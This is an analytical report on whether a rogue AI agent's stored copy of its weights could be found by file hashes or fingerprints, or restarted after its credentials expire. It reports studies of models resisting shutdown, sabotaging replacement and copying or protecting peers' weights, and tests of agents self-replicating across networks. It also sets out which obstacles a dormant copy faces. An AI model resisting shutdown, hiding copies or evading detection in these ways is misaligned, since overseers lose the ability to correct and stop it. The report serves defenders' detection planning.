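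The wording of other instructions had a larger effect. Futurism reported that o3's 79 sabotages came in runs without an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, a rate more than ten times that with the instruction. Palisade's post reports that another OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of tests with one prompt that included a clear instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is sceptical of Palisade's later results. When the prompt told models to comply, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but stayed at 72 percent in Grok 4. The paper argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

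A copy might also be worth something to another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether eight leading models would protect another AI. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it either graded another agent's work or managed files that included the other agent's weights. Grading honestly or handling the files faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown or the loss of its weights. The model had no instruction to prevent this, only records of how the two agents had worked together before, which gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

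All eight models protected the other agent to some extent, even when the records described it as uncooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 percent. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31 percent of the time on average when it had a peer, compared with 1 percent when it was alone.

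*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the main tests on five of the models in 2026. The results went in the same direction in most scenarios, with more protection for more trusted peers, but some rates differed. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were more than 20 percentage points away from the published figures, and the original researchers did not get their earlier figures either when they re-ran that model in their own setup. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade, and the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI.

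This last result makes it less likely that the models were defending AI systems as a group, or that they saw the other agent's survival as a form of their own. Some apparently object to any colleague losing its place. Another agent with a friendly history might therefore want to help a stored copy, and the tests suggest that it would need no instruction to do so. But the models in the file tests only had to keep a file from disappearing, not find hardware for the other agent and run it.

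In March 2026, according to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found that much of the blackmail and sabotage in the earlier self-preservation results came from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Without such language, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and businesses hardly ever use it in their own prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts did not contain such language either. The finding therefore explains much of the earlier behaviour but not the peer-preservation results.

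Two other studies of Gemini models show how much their behaviour can depend on a few words. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, tested the models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason for sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. It attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", which included too much role-playing and too much pursuit of the goal. In one case from *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a model summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the sabotage rate from 6.2 to 0.2 percent.

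The paper on that test presents such results as a way to tell real misalignment from behaviour that the prompt produced. The sentence about wiping the model's weights can't quite separate the two. Removing that dramatic line would stop a model that was playing a part, but it would also leave a model that wanted to keep its weights with no reason to act, since nobody would be threatening them. The result does show that the model rarely resisted replacement when the prompt did not mention its weights.

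Recent shutdown tests suggest that the agents which resist are mostly concerned with whether the request is genuine, rather than with their own survival. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave seven current models a way to check that a request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent in recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent. Refusals were usually more common when the models could not check the request, and Claude Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23 percent.

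When the models gave a reason, they most often said the request looked suspicious, the task came first, or they had nearly finished. None of the named categories concerned the model's own survival, though 8 to 17 percent of cases fell under "other". Stated reasons may not be the real ones, and on the programming tasks about half the non-compliant responses gave no reason. But an agent that resists because it wants to finish a task would gain little from a stored copy of its weights.

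## Whether stored weights can be found by their file hashes

A copy is more likely to be found if someone can recognise the file without already knowing where it is. A storage company may hold billions of files and has no reason to open most of them. But if investigators can specify exactly which file they want, a computer can check for it without a person opening any files. Internet companies already check for abuse images and malware this way.

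### From a file to a number

A cryptographic hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any ordinary size into a short number. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), from the American standards institute NIST, defines one widely used function, SHA-256, which accepts files of up to about two million terabytes.

The computer reads the file as a long string of bits and pads the end so that the length is a multiple of 512. It starts from a fixed 256-bit number, mixes the first block of 512 bits into it, mixes the second block into the result, and continues to the end of the file. The final 256-bit number is the hash, which people usually write as 64 characters. The 1.05 TB model from the storage example has about 16 billion blocks. At one gigabyte a second, a computer would process them in less than 18 minutes.

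Identical files always give the same hash, whatever their names and wherever they are. Different files could in theory share one, because the number of possible hashes is finite, but with n different files the chance that any two of them do is only about

n² / 2²⁵⁷

The chance that any two of a trillion different files share a SHA-256 hash by accident is roughly 4 in 10⁵⁴. Nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so a developer could give a storage company the hash of a secret model without revealing any of the weights.

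A storage company could use file hashes to find copies of open-weight models. Hugging Face identifies large files by the SHA-256 hash of their contents, according to its *Xet History & Overview*. For example, its *git-large-r / model.safetensors* page lists a 1.58 GB file whose hash begins with 3effa298. A storage company could put the full hash on a list and compare it with the hash of every file its customers store. A match would show that an account held an exact copy. Developers often split large models into many files, so the list would need a hash for each, although a single match would justify checking the rest of the account.

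The company would have to compile the list itself. In a forum reply in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, Triskel Data Deterministic AI says that Hugging Face has no public search by hash and suggests that users build their own index.

An exact hash matches only an unaltered file, so a developer would have to list the hash of every saved version of a model, including training checkpoints.

### What a match means

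If the model is closed, only its developer and any companies authorised to run it can lawfully hold copies. A hash match anywhere else means the weights have leaked. The match doesn't show who put the file there, and an employee or an outside thief may be a more likely explanation than a rogue agent, but any of these would justify an investigation.

Most hash matches for an open-weight model will point to people who are doing nothing wrong. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase all use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheaper. Hugging Face used one, GLM 5.2, to analyse the July break-in by rogue agents after the safety guardrails of leading American models had blocked the work. A host that flagged copies of GLM 5.2 as suspicious would have flagged Hugging Face's investigation.

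The difference comes from how many lawful copies there are:

chance that a match belongs to a rogue agent = rogue agents' copies / all matching copies

Suppose a host stores 20,000 copies of a popular open model and a rogue agent left one of them. Each hash match then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the agent's copy, so the host would need some other reason to suspect a particular account. If the model is closed and the host has excluded the authorised copies, the agent's copy may be the only match left.

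A file whose hash matches an open-weight model is suspicious on the server of a company that never installed that model, even though anyone may download the weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes intruders who break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models, which then run at the victim's expense. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group said that one case involved a Chinese cyber-espionage group. A company knows which models it has installed and its host generally doesn't, so it makes more sense for customers to search their own servers for open-weight files than for the host to do it.

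A closed model can also lose its advantage if its weights leak widely. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Once thousands of curious people have downloaded a leaked file, a match no longer helps identify who took it. A hash list is therefore most useful while a leak is still small, such as when an agent has stored one or two copies and told nobody.

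### The lists that companies already use

The largest established hash lists cover images and videos of child sexual abuse. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs the national clearing house for reports. It had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had 3,224,085 hashes and 54 subscribing members, according to its *All-time hash data*. Companies also contribute hashes, and Google's *Transparency Report* puts its contribution to NCMEC's database at 2.6 million.

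These lists catch copies of known files. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, 48 percent of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28 percent of them unique. The rest were duplicates, which a computer can recognise without anyone viewing them again. An exact hash list misses a new image until somebody finds it and adds its hash.

This limit would matter less for weights, because the developer has the original file and could add its hash to the list on the day it saves the model, before any leak. Nobody would have to judge whether the contents were illegal, though whoever keeps the list would have to check that companies submitted only their own unreleased files.

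The image lists also show what can go wrong after a match. Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected abuse material in AI training data, and none included information that would help identify an offender or a victim. NCMEC says the company's reports improved in early 2026. A host that reported every copy of a popular open-weight model would also produce many reports of little use. Incompatible hash formats have caused delays too. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes how NCMEC and Thorn, another child-safety organisation, had to rehash more than 220,000 known videos before Google's and Meta's systems could use them. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on SHA-256 from the start.

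Security companies keep similar databases of malware. VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many scanners, lets users look up earlier results by hash. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear beside the files on Hugging Face, so people could see a warning before downloading a model. This comes close to what a weights list would need, because it attaches outside security information to individual model files on the largest platform for sharing them. But the scanners look for files that would harm the person who opens them, so stolen weights with no malicious code would pass.

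### No known list for stolen weights

No cloud provider, developer or government appears to have publicly proposed or adopted a hash list for stolen weights. Private arrangements may exist, since a developer whose weights had been stolen might quietly ask a few large hosts to look for them. Published work on related problems is mostly about keeping weights from leaving the developer's systems or detecting an agent that is running.

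Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, come closest to asking whether stored weights can be found by their file hashes. They interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about how outsiders could detect AI systems beyond human control, and listed 12 observable traces. They consider an agent's network traffic to the companies that run large models the most reliable detection point in computing infrastructure, because few companies can supply the computing power these models need. An inactive copy produces no such traffic. They also expect the theft of weights to become a less central concern as agents' abilities depend more on access to these companies' services. Of the 12 traces, unexpected replication across infrastructure is the most likely to reveal a copy, but they rate the feasibility of spotting it as low without a regulator's access to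 private data.

Other proposals would act before a copy reached storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring a model's use works only if it covers every running instance, and suggests keeping the weights in a handful of known data centres. That would also make a hash match easier to interpret, because every copy elsewhere would be unauthorised. The paper warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would have an outside verifier hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. This record is meant for checking compliance with agreements, but it might also help investigators work out whether something as large as a model had left.

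A standard from the company OPAQUE would tie weights to approved hardware. If it worked, a stolen file would be useless on other machines, so finding it would be less urgent. However, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

Advice on emergencies has the same emphasis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) tells governments to strengthen the security that protects weights. Gruetzemacher warns about dormant clones, but his framework doesn't cover detection. He adds that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. That is plausible for a system that is disrupting the world, but it doesn't help anyone find a stored file.

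The gap is odd, because the method is old and cheap to run, and developers already have what they need to make the list of hashes. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI could have sent the hashes of the models involved to the largest storage companies. If they had found no matches, that would have been better evidence than OpenAI's word that no copy existed, though not proof. Developers may hold back because sending the hashes would mean admitting that a leak was possible. Hosts also have little reason to search billions of files for something that nobody has yet reported finding.

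### Recognising an altered model

Researchers have developed other methods, called fingerprinting, to recognise a model after somebody has changed it, mainly so that developers can prove a rival has copied their work. They usually test these methods on models altered by fine-tuning (further training), quantization (storing each parameter in fewer bits), pruning (removing some parameters) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

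Some fingerprints are computed from the weights themselves. *SELF* (2025) summarises each model's weights mathematically, computes a distance between two models, and counts them as related if it is below 24. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, with six models that other people had made by fine-tuning it. All six were at a distance of less than 13, while two older measures missed some of them.

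*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) introduces a fingerprint called TrFP, which gave a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in the test. Two older measures, PCS and ICS, gave clearly lower scores for some of the same models. On pruned versions of Llama 2 7B, PCS fell almost to zero and ICS stayed below 0.58. An investigator who relied on either older measure could have missed the relationship, so a failed match with one method is weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

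*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested fingerprints on models altered by two levels of quantization, two pruning methods and fine-tuning on four datasets, including mathematics problems and conversations in French. To make the comparison between datasets fair, the researchers adjusted the length of training so that the model processed about the same amount of text from each. If a fingerprint did worse after training on one dataset, the kind of text would be a more likely cause than the amount.

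Other fingerprints rely on behaviour. The developer trains the model to give particular answers to particular questions, and later asks a suspect model those questions. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), these planted answers still worked after quantization, and most of the marked models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. A reliable score can take many questions. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses 11 planted answers in each of 12 languages and asks every question 50 times, so one complete check requires 6,600 replies. A reply counts only if it begins with the planted text. One planted answer moves a language's score by about nine points, so the paper gives more weight to the average over all 12 languages.

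A suspect model may also have instructions that change how it answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tested this, for instance by telling marked models to reply only in English whatever the question's language. It also merged each marked model with another in four ways and at nine mixing ratios, making 36 combinations per model.

The table shows what these methods could do about an inactive copy.

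| Method | What the investigator needs | Use against an inactive copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file hash | A readable file and a list of hashes | Searching large stores for unaltered files |
| Fingerprint from the weights | A readable file and the original model | Confirming where a suspicious file came from |
| Planted answers | A running model and a mark made before the leak | None until somebody runs the file |

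If a model was trained to give a planted answer to a particular question, that answer could expose a copy that had been restarted and was taking questions from strangers. An inactive copy can't answer questions. Investigators who already had the file could run it in isolation and ask the question, but a developer with the original weights could usually compare the two files directly instead.

False matches are the main obstacle to using fingerprints for a wide search. An exact hash produces practically none, but a fingerprint relies on a threshold, and loosening it catches more altered copies but also more unrelated models. *SELF* includes a test for false claims, in which somebody tries to pass off an independent model as a copy of their own. But research comparisons involve few models compared with the number a storage company might hold. If a method makes no mistakes on n unrelated models,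 we can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A perfect result on 100 models is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, which could give a host that checked 100,000 unrelated models up to 3,000 false matches to investigate.

That error rate would matter much less when checking a single file that investigators already suspected, so fingerprints are better suited to confirming that a suspicious file contains the weights than to searching for it. A short hash that stays similar when the weights change slightly could eventually make wider searches practical. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) describes such hashes, but for a type of network used mainly on images and typically far smaller than a leading language model.

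### Who can look, and where

The obvious place to begin is the developer's own systems, which it can search without asking anyone. On 29 July, OpenAI discovered a second, little-used version of its model, which suggests that even the owner may not know where every copy is.

Searching other people's storage for stolen weights depends on the host's cooperation. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) points out that American law does not require companies to scan for child abuse material, although they must report it once they become aware of it. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, a guide to safety measures for online platforms, says that the use of detection technology varies widely between platforms. Just over 300 companies sent reports to NCMEC in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75 percent of the reports. This may be because a few large companies hold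 most of the material, or because many of the others hardly look for it. Britain's codes under the Online Safety Act now require services to use hash matching for this material. If governments had to pass laws before companies would search consistently for abuse images, a voluntary search for stolen weights would probably have large gaps.

A host can also check only the files it can read. Many services limit their own access to customers' data for good privacy and security reasons, and few customers would give up that protection to help an AI company find a lost model.

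These limits multiply. As a rough illustration,

chance of a find = c × r × m

where c is the chance that the copy is with a host that searches, r the chance that the host can read the file, and m the chance that it matches the list exactly. If c is 0.6 and the other two are 0.7, the chance of a find is about 29 percent, close to the 30 percent in the earlier example. If every host took part, it would rise to 49 percent.

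No host can search a disk that is offline. Police can check devices they have seized against a list of hashes. *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List*, by Barnhart of the forensic technology company Cellebrite, describes this practice for abuse images. But police first need a reason to seize the device, so a hash list would rarely start an investigation into offline copies, though it would speed up one already under way.

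An inactive copy doesn't change, so defenders could still identify it by the same hash in five years, and more hosts may have joined the search by then. If a copy had a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, independently of the years before, it would have a 59 percent chance of going undiscovered for five years and a 35 percent chance for ten. Repeating the same search on the same storage would add little, so these chances would probably fall more slowly unless more hosts took part or the searches improved.

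## Whether a copy can be restarted after its access has expired

A weights file that goes undiscovered for five years does not change, but the accounts, keys and machines around it do. Whether the copy can still be restarted depends partly on how much of that access has expired, and even more on whether anyone is still there to try restarting it.

### What a restart needs

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides making a working copy into four steps. A system has to gain access to a machine, transfer the weights and code to it, install and start the software that runs the model, and start the harness. An agent that has stored its weights has done only part of the second step. The weights are outside the developer's systems, but probably on a storage server without the processors to run them.

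| What a restart needs | Why | How it can fail while the copy is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A person or program to begin | The file cannot load itself | Nobody who knew about the copy is left, or defenders have removed the program |
| Hardware with enough memory | The weights have to fit in the processors' fast memory | The machine has a new owner or a new job |
| Software | The model needs a program to run it and a harness | The harness was on a machine that defenders seized |
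| An account or machine | Someone has to be able to read the file and log in where it will run | Passwords change, keys expire and accounts close |
| Money | Processors cost far more to rent than storage | The agent's funds run out, or a payment company freezes them |

The memory requirement follows from the size of the file:

processors needed = file size ÷ memory per processor, rounded up

Processors with 80 GB of memory each are common in data centres. Two of them can hold a 119 GB file, with 41 GB left as working memory for the text that the model is processing. A 1.05 TB file needs at least fourteen just to hold it, which would leave only 70 GB of working memory. Data centres often put eight such processors in one server, so restarting from the larger file would probably take two full servers with a fast connection between them.

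Better hardware or a smaller file reduces the number of processors needed. Eight of the 180 GB processors in the earlier cost example can hold the larger model. Converting the file from one byte per parameter to half a byte would let seven 80 GB processors hold it. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 GB and fits on one 80 GB processor. A small model could therefore run on many machines, but a very large one needs equipment that few people outside companies, universities and governments own.

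### Why access runs out

Many credentials stop working by design. When a program logs in to a cloud service, the service often issues a token, a temporary pass that the program has to renew while it runs. An inactive copy can't renew its token. Organisations also rotate long-lasting keys, replacing them from time to time so that the old ones no longer open the account.

If nobody pays for an account, the provider will eventually suspend it and may delete its contents. Deletion is worse for the agent than an expired password, because it removes the weights themselves. An agent that uses somebody else's account avoids the bill, but the owner could close the account or change the login at any time.

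After an incident, investigators revoke the credentials they find in logs and on seized machines, so the agent's logins are most likely to fail when it needs its backup.

Web certificates are one kind of credential with a public timetable for shorter lifetimes. A web certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of a website. Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on the rules in a voluntary group called the CA/Browser Forum. The group's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), passed in April, cuts the longest permitted lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted for it and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported it, and no member voted against it.

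The maximum lifetime of a certificate is falling in stages, which Helme lists in *Shorter certificates are coming*. It dropped to 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, and will drop to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. A certificate issued on 7 October 2026 can therefore last until about 25 April 2027. Issuers will also have to check more often that an applicant controls the web address. They can now rely on a check for many months, but by 2029 they will be able to rely on it for only 10 days. A running server can renew its certificate automatically, but one that has been off for a year will restart with an expired certificate.

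The 47-day rule covers only certificates for public web servers. These certificates aren't used to open storage accounts or pay for processors. An expired certificate might disable a website that a restarted agent had meant to use, but it would not stop anyone from loading the weights.

The CA/Browser Forum shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates partly because its members consider revocation unreliable. Revocation requires several parties to act, and they often act late or not at all. Browsers enforce expiry dates without anyone having to notice a problem. Similarly, defenders can revoke only the agent logins they know about, while expiry also disables logins held by a copy that nobody has discovered.

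### Old credentials that still work

Many credentials have no expiry date, and their owners leave them in place for years. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for passwords and keys that programmers have published by mistake, retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 percent in January 2026.

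Credentials that leaked more recently are only slightly more likely to still be valid. The share still valid was 66 percent for those from 2023, 70 percent for 2024 and 77 percent for 2025. When owners do cancel a leaked credential, they therefore seem to do so early in most cases. Among the 2022 credentials that still worked in January 2025, only about 9 percent stopped working over the following year. If an agent held a key like these, waiting another year before a restart would add little risk of losing access.

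This is a serious objection to the idea that a stored copy soon loses all its access. GitGuardian says companies avoid replacing keys because they are afraid of breaking working systems that depend on them. This problem is familiar, and AI will not make it go away. Long-lasting credentials made up about 60 percent of the security policy breaches GitGuardian counted.

But the figure is probably too high for a rogue agent's credentials. GitGuardian tracked only credentials that worked when it first tested them, so its sample excluded any that had already expired. Most of the owners had also done nothing about the leak, and many may not have known of it, whereas investigators would contact the owner of an account that appeared in the logs of a major break-in. GitGuardian also sells tools for dealing with leaked credentials, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, although its method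 of retesting the same credentials is sound.

A working key may not open anything useful either. Most keys in public code give access to services such as a database or a search service, and few would provide fourteen expensive processors. Restarting a copy with old logins may require at least two that still work, one for the storage account and one for a machine that can run the model. If each has a 64 percent chance of working and the chances are independent, the chance that both work is 41 percent.

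A running agent that lost a login could look for another. It might well find one, since GitGuardian found 28.6 million new credentials in public code in 2025. An inactive copy cannot search, so it loses access permanently when its old logins stop working, unless someone else finds a way in.

### Tests of whether agents can obtain computing power

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how well a running agent could find new hardware. *RepliBench* introduced its set of tests in April 2025. AISI started from the outcome of an AI system copying itself across the internet and split the process into skills until it reached ones it could test, which produced 20 families of tasks in four areas. It simulated outside services such as payment companies where it could, and ran everything in a sealed environment.

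The table gives one or two families from each area. The results in the third column are AISI's general descriptions and mostly refer to the whole area.

| Task family and area | What the agent had to do | How models did in April 2025 | Does a restart from a stored copy need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight exfiltration (obtaining weights) | Move weights to another server past security measures of varying strength | Struggled against more realistic defences | No, the file is already out |
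| Cloud signup (obtaining resources) | Open an account, including email and phone checks | Good at using cloud providers' websites | Yes, unless an old account still works |
| Identity check (obtaining resources) | Satisfy a simple check of a person's photograph and identity document | Failed completely | Yes, where the provider or bank asks for one |
| Recursive replication (replicating onto compute) | Set up a model and agent on other machines, and have the copy do the same | Struggled | Yes, at least the setting up |
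| Command and control (persistence) | Build a system for directing a network of machines | Struggled | Only to stay running afterwards |

As the last column shows, a stored copy only spares the agent from stealing the weights. The agent still has to obtain hardware, install itself on it and stay there, and AISI found models weakest at the last two steps.

The headline score needs some care. The best of the seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of them even in the hardest version. But AISI used a measure called pass@10, which is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model can reach 50 percent on this measure with a success rate of only 6.7 percent per attempt:

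1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

A rate like that may not matter to an agent that can keep retrying, but it would matter to one whose first failure raises an alarm.

On 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in reality.

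These results are more than a year old, and AISI expected the identity check to become much easier for models as image generators improved. Mythos 5 found an email provider that didn't ask for payment, which suggests that an agent may not need to pass the hardest check if it can find a company with an easier one.

Pan and colleagues gave agents built on 32 models access to a suitable machine and told them to make a separate, working copy of themselves on it. Each agent had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. Larger models generally did better, with success rates rising from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion.

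*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a threat, an automatic process that kept shutting down the agent's instances. The agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines under common management, and had instructions to keep the service available. It could escape the shutdowns only by setting up a new, separate service for itself. Fourteen of the 21 model configurations never did this. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, did it in 70 percent of runs. Several models detected the shutdowns but started more instances in the same place, where the process removed them again. One Mistral model started new instances in every run but never moved. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. Still, the failures occurred even though the agents had free access to hardware and could observe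 the shutdowns.

### Palisade's test of copying across a network

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into a machine and copy a model onto it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each agent ran on one machine and began without access to the second. Its prompt told it to break into the second machine, put a model and harness there, and start them. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments.

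The agents built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they copied the 119 GB weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at installing a model, not self-copying.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies in all runs |
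|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |

Refusals greatly affect some models' results. GPT-5.4, for example, declined the task in 46 of its 82 runs. Success rates have still risen sharply between generations. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of its runs, and GPT-5, released that August, succeeded in none.

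Palisade also showed that a copy could make further copies. Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The agent installed itself on a machine in the United States, that copy installed itself on one in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed itself on one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped the experiment.

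The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and a login stored where an intruder could find it, which Air and colleagues say is rare in real web applications. Every target also had the processors and disk space to run the model, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

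In the step-by-step results, Qwen3.6-27B got its complete weights onto a machine that could run them in 27 runs, but it got the copy to answer requests in only 16 of those. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35. Starting the model therefore sometimes failed even when a capable agent had the complete weights on a suitable machine.

Another part of the study comes close to a restart from storage. After a successful run, the researchers saved the whole state of the second machine, including the weights, software and settings the agent had left there. They later loaded this state and set the copied agent to work on a new target. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the restarted copy produced another working copy in 10 of 114 runs, or 9 percent. A stored agent can therefore be restarted with its abilities mostly intact. But the researchers had saved far more than a weights file, and they supplied the hardware,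 loaded the copy and gave it its instructions.

In every test described here, a running agent made the new copy. Someone had already started that agent on working hardware or given it access to a company's model. None of the tests began with a file on a disk and nobody to load it. Better scores are therefore stronger evidence of the danger from an instance that survives a clean-up than of the value of a backup after all the instances are gone. Agents that are better at copying themselves may even have less use for backups, since a surviving instance could quickly replace lost ones. Each copy in Palisade's study took only 30 to 60 minutes to set up.

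An agent might leave a small program behind to begin the restart. That program would need a machine and working credentials of its own throughout the wait, and somebody might notice it. It would face the same expiry dates as the agent's other access, with much less ability to deal with an unexpected change. (Dormant microbes don't have this problem, because the cell carries its own means of waking up.)

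### A person who owns the hardware

A person who finds the file on a disk they control, and who has the hardware to run it, doesn't need the agent's passwords, money or accounts to restart it. They can also take as long as they like to get the software working. This is the best reply to the claim that an inactive copy becomes useless when its access expires.

Needing the agent's old credentials can greatly reduce the chance of a restart. Suppose a restart requires the two logins from the earlier example, which have a 41 percent chance of both working, and then succeeds at Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 16 in 27. The overall chance is about 24 percent, even if somebody is certain to try. The owner of the disk and the hardware doesn't need those logins, so their chance is 59 percent, or higher if they know what they are doing. These numbers come from very different settings, so they only illustrate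 how much the old logins matter.

Whether the reply applies depends on the model and on the state of the file.

| What the person finds | Can they restart it without the agent's credentials? |
|---|---|
| An unaltered open-weight model | Yes, but they could have downloaded the same file |
| An open-weight model that the agent has trained further | Yes, and this file may be the only source of the changes |
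| A small closed model, not encrypted | Probably, if they have or can write software that fits it |
| A very large closed model, not encrypted | Only with something like the fourteen processors in the example, and suitable software |
| An encrypted file without the key | No |
| The notes and instructions of an agent that used a company's model | Only if a company will serve that model to them, or another model will do |

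The reply is strongest for small models, which run on hardware many people already own. Pan and colleagues point out that models with 14 billion parameters can run on personal computers, and Air and colleagues think that Qwen3.6-27B can run on the best consumer hardware. But most of these models are open-weight, so their files are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents found this out and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

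Closed models, for which a secret copy would matter most, are harder for a stranger to use than public ones. Standard software supports the designs of popular public models but may not recognise a closed model's design. The file may also lack the settings that describe how its numbers fit together. A skilled team could probably work these out, since the names and sizes of the parts in a weights file reveal a lot. A curious person with one gaming computer probably couldn't, and wouldn't have enough memory to run a frontier model anyway.

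Pan and colleagues point out that if an agent calls a company's model over the internet, all its copies stop when the company switches off the server.

A copy restarted without the old notes and instructions may do nothing to advance the agent's unfinished task. The copy could still be a serious leak for defenders, particularly if a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre finds it.

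Cancelling the agent's logins after an incident will therefore not disable a copy on someone else's machine. Investigators would also have to contact the owners of any machines where the agent might have left files, and ask them to keep any unfamiliar weights as evidence without running them. Investigators should start with the owners who have many processors, because those owners could run the model that same day.

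## How quickly a stored model goes out of date

A copy restarted after a year in storage has all the abilities it had before, but some of its facts are wrong, some of the software it learned to use has changed, and newer models have overtaken it. Search tools can correct many of the facts and some of the software knowledge. They do much less to help it compete with newer models, which reduce the old copy's value the most.

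### Facts that have changed

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how models handle later changes by asking them who holds a particular position and comparing the answers with a timeline of holders. A model may name the current holder, a past holder or someone who never held the position. One of the models, Llama 2 7B Chat, has a cutoff of September 2022, and the researchers compared its answers with the facts in April 2026, 43 months later. A restarted copy would be in the same situation. It would still be right about every position that had not changed hands, but it could not tell from its weights which ones those were.

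*TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events from 2015 to 2025. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and dropped markedly for events from 2023 to 2025. Most of the models also refused to answer questions about these later events much more often. The models had training cutoffs in 2023, so the 2023 to 2025 average combines events from before and after the cutoffs and can't show how sudden the drop was.

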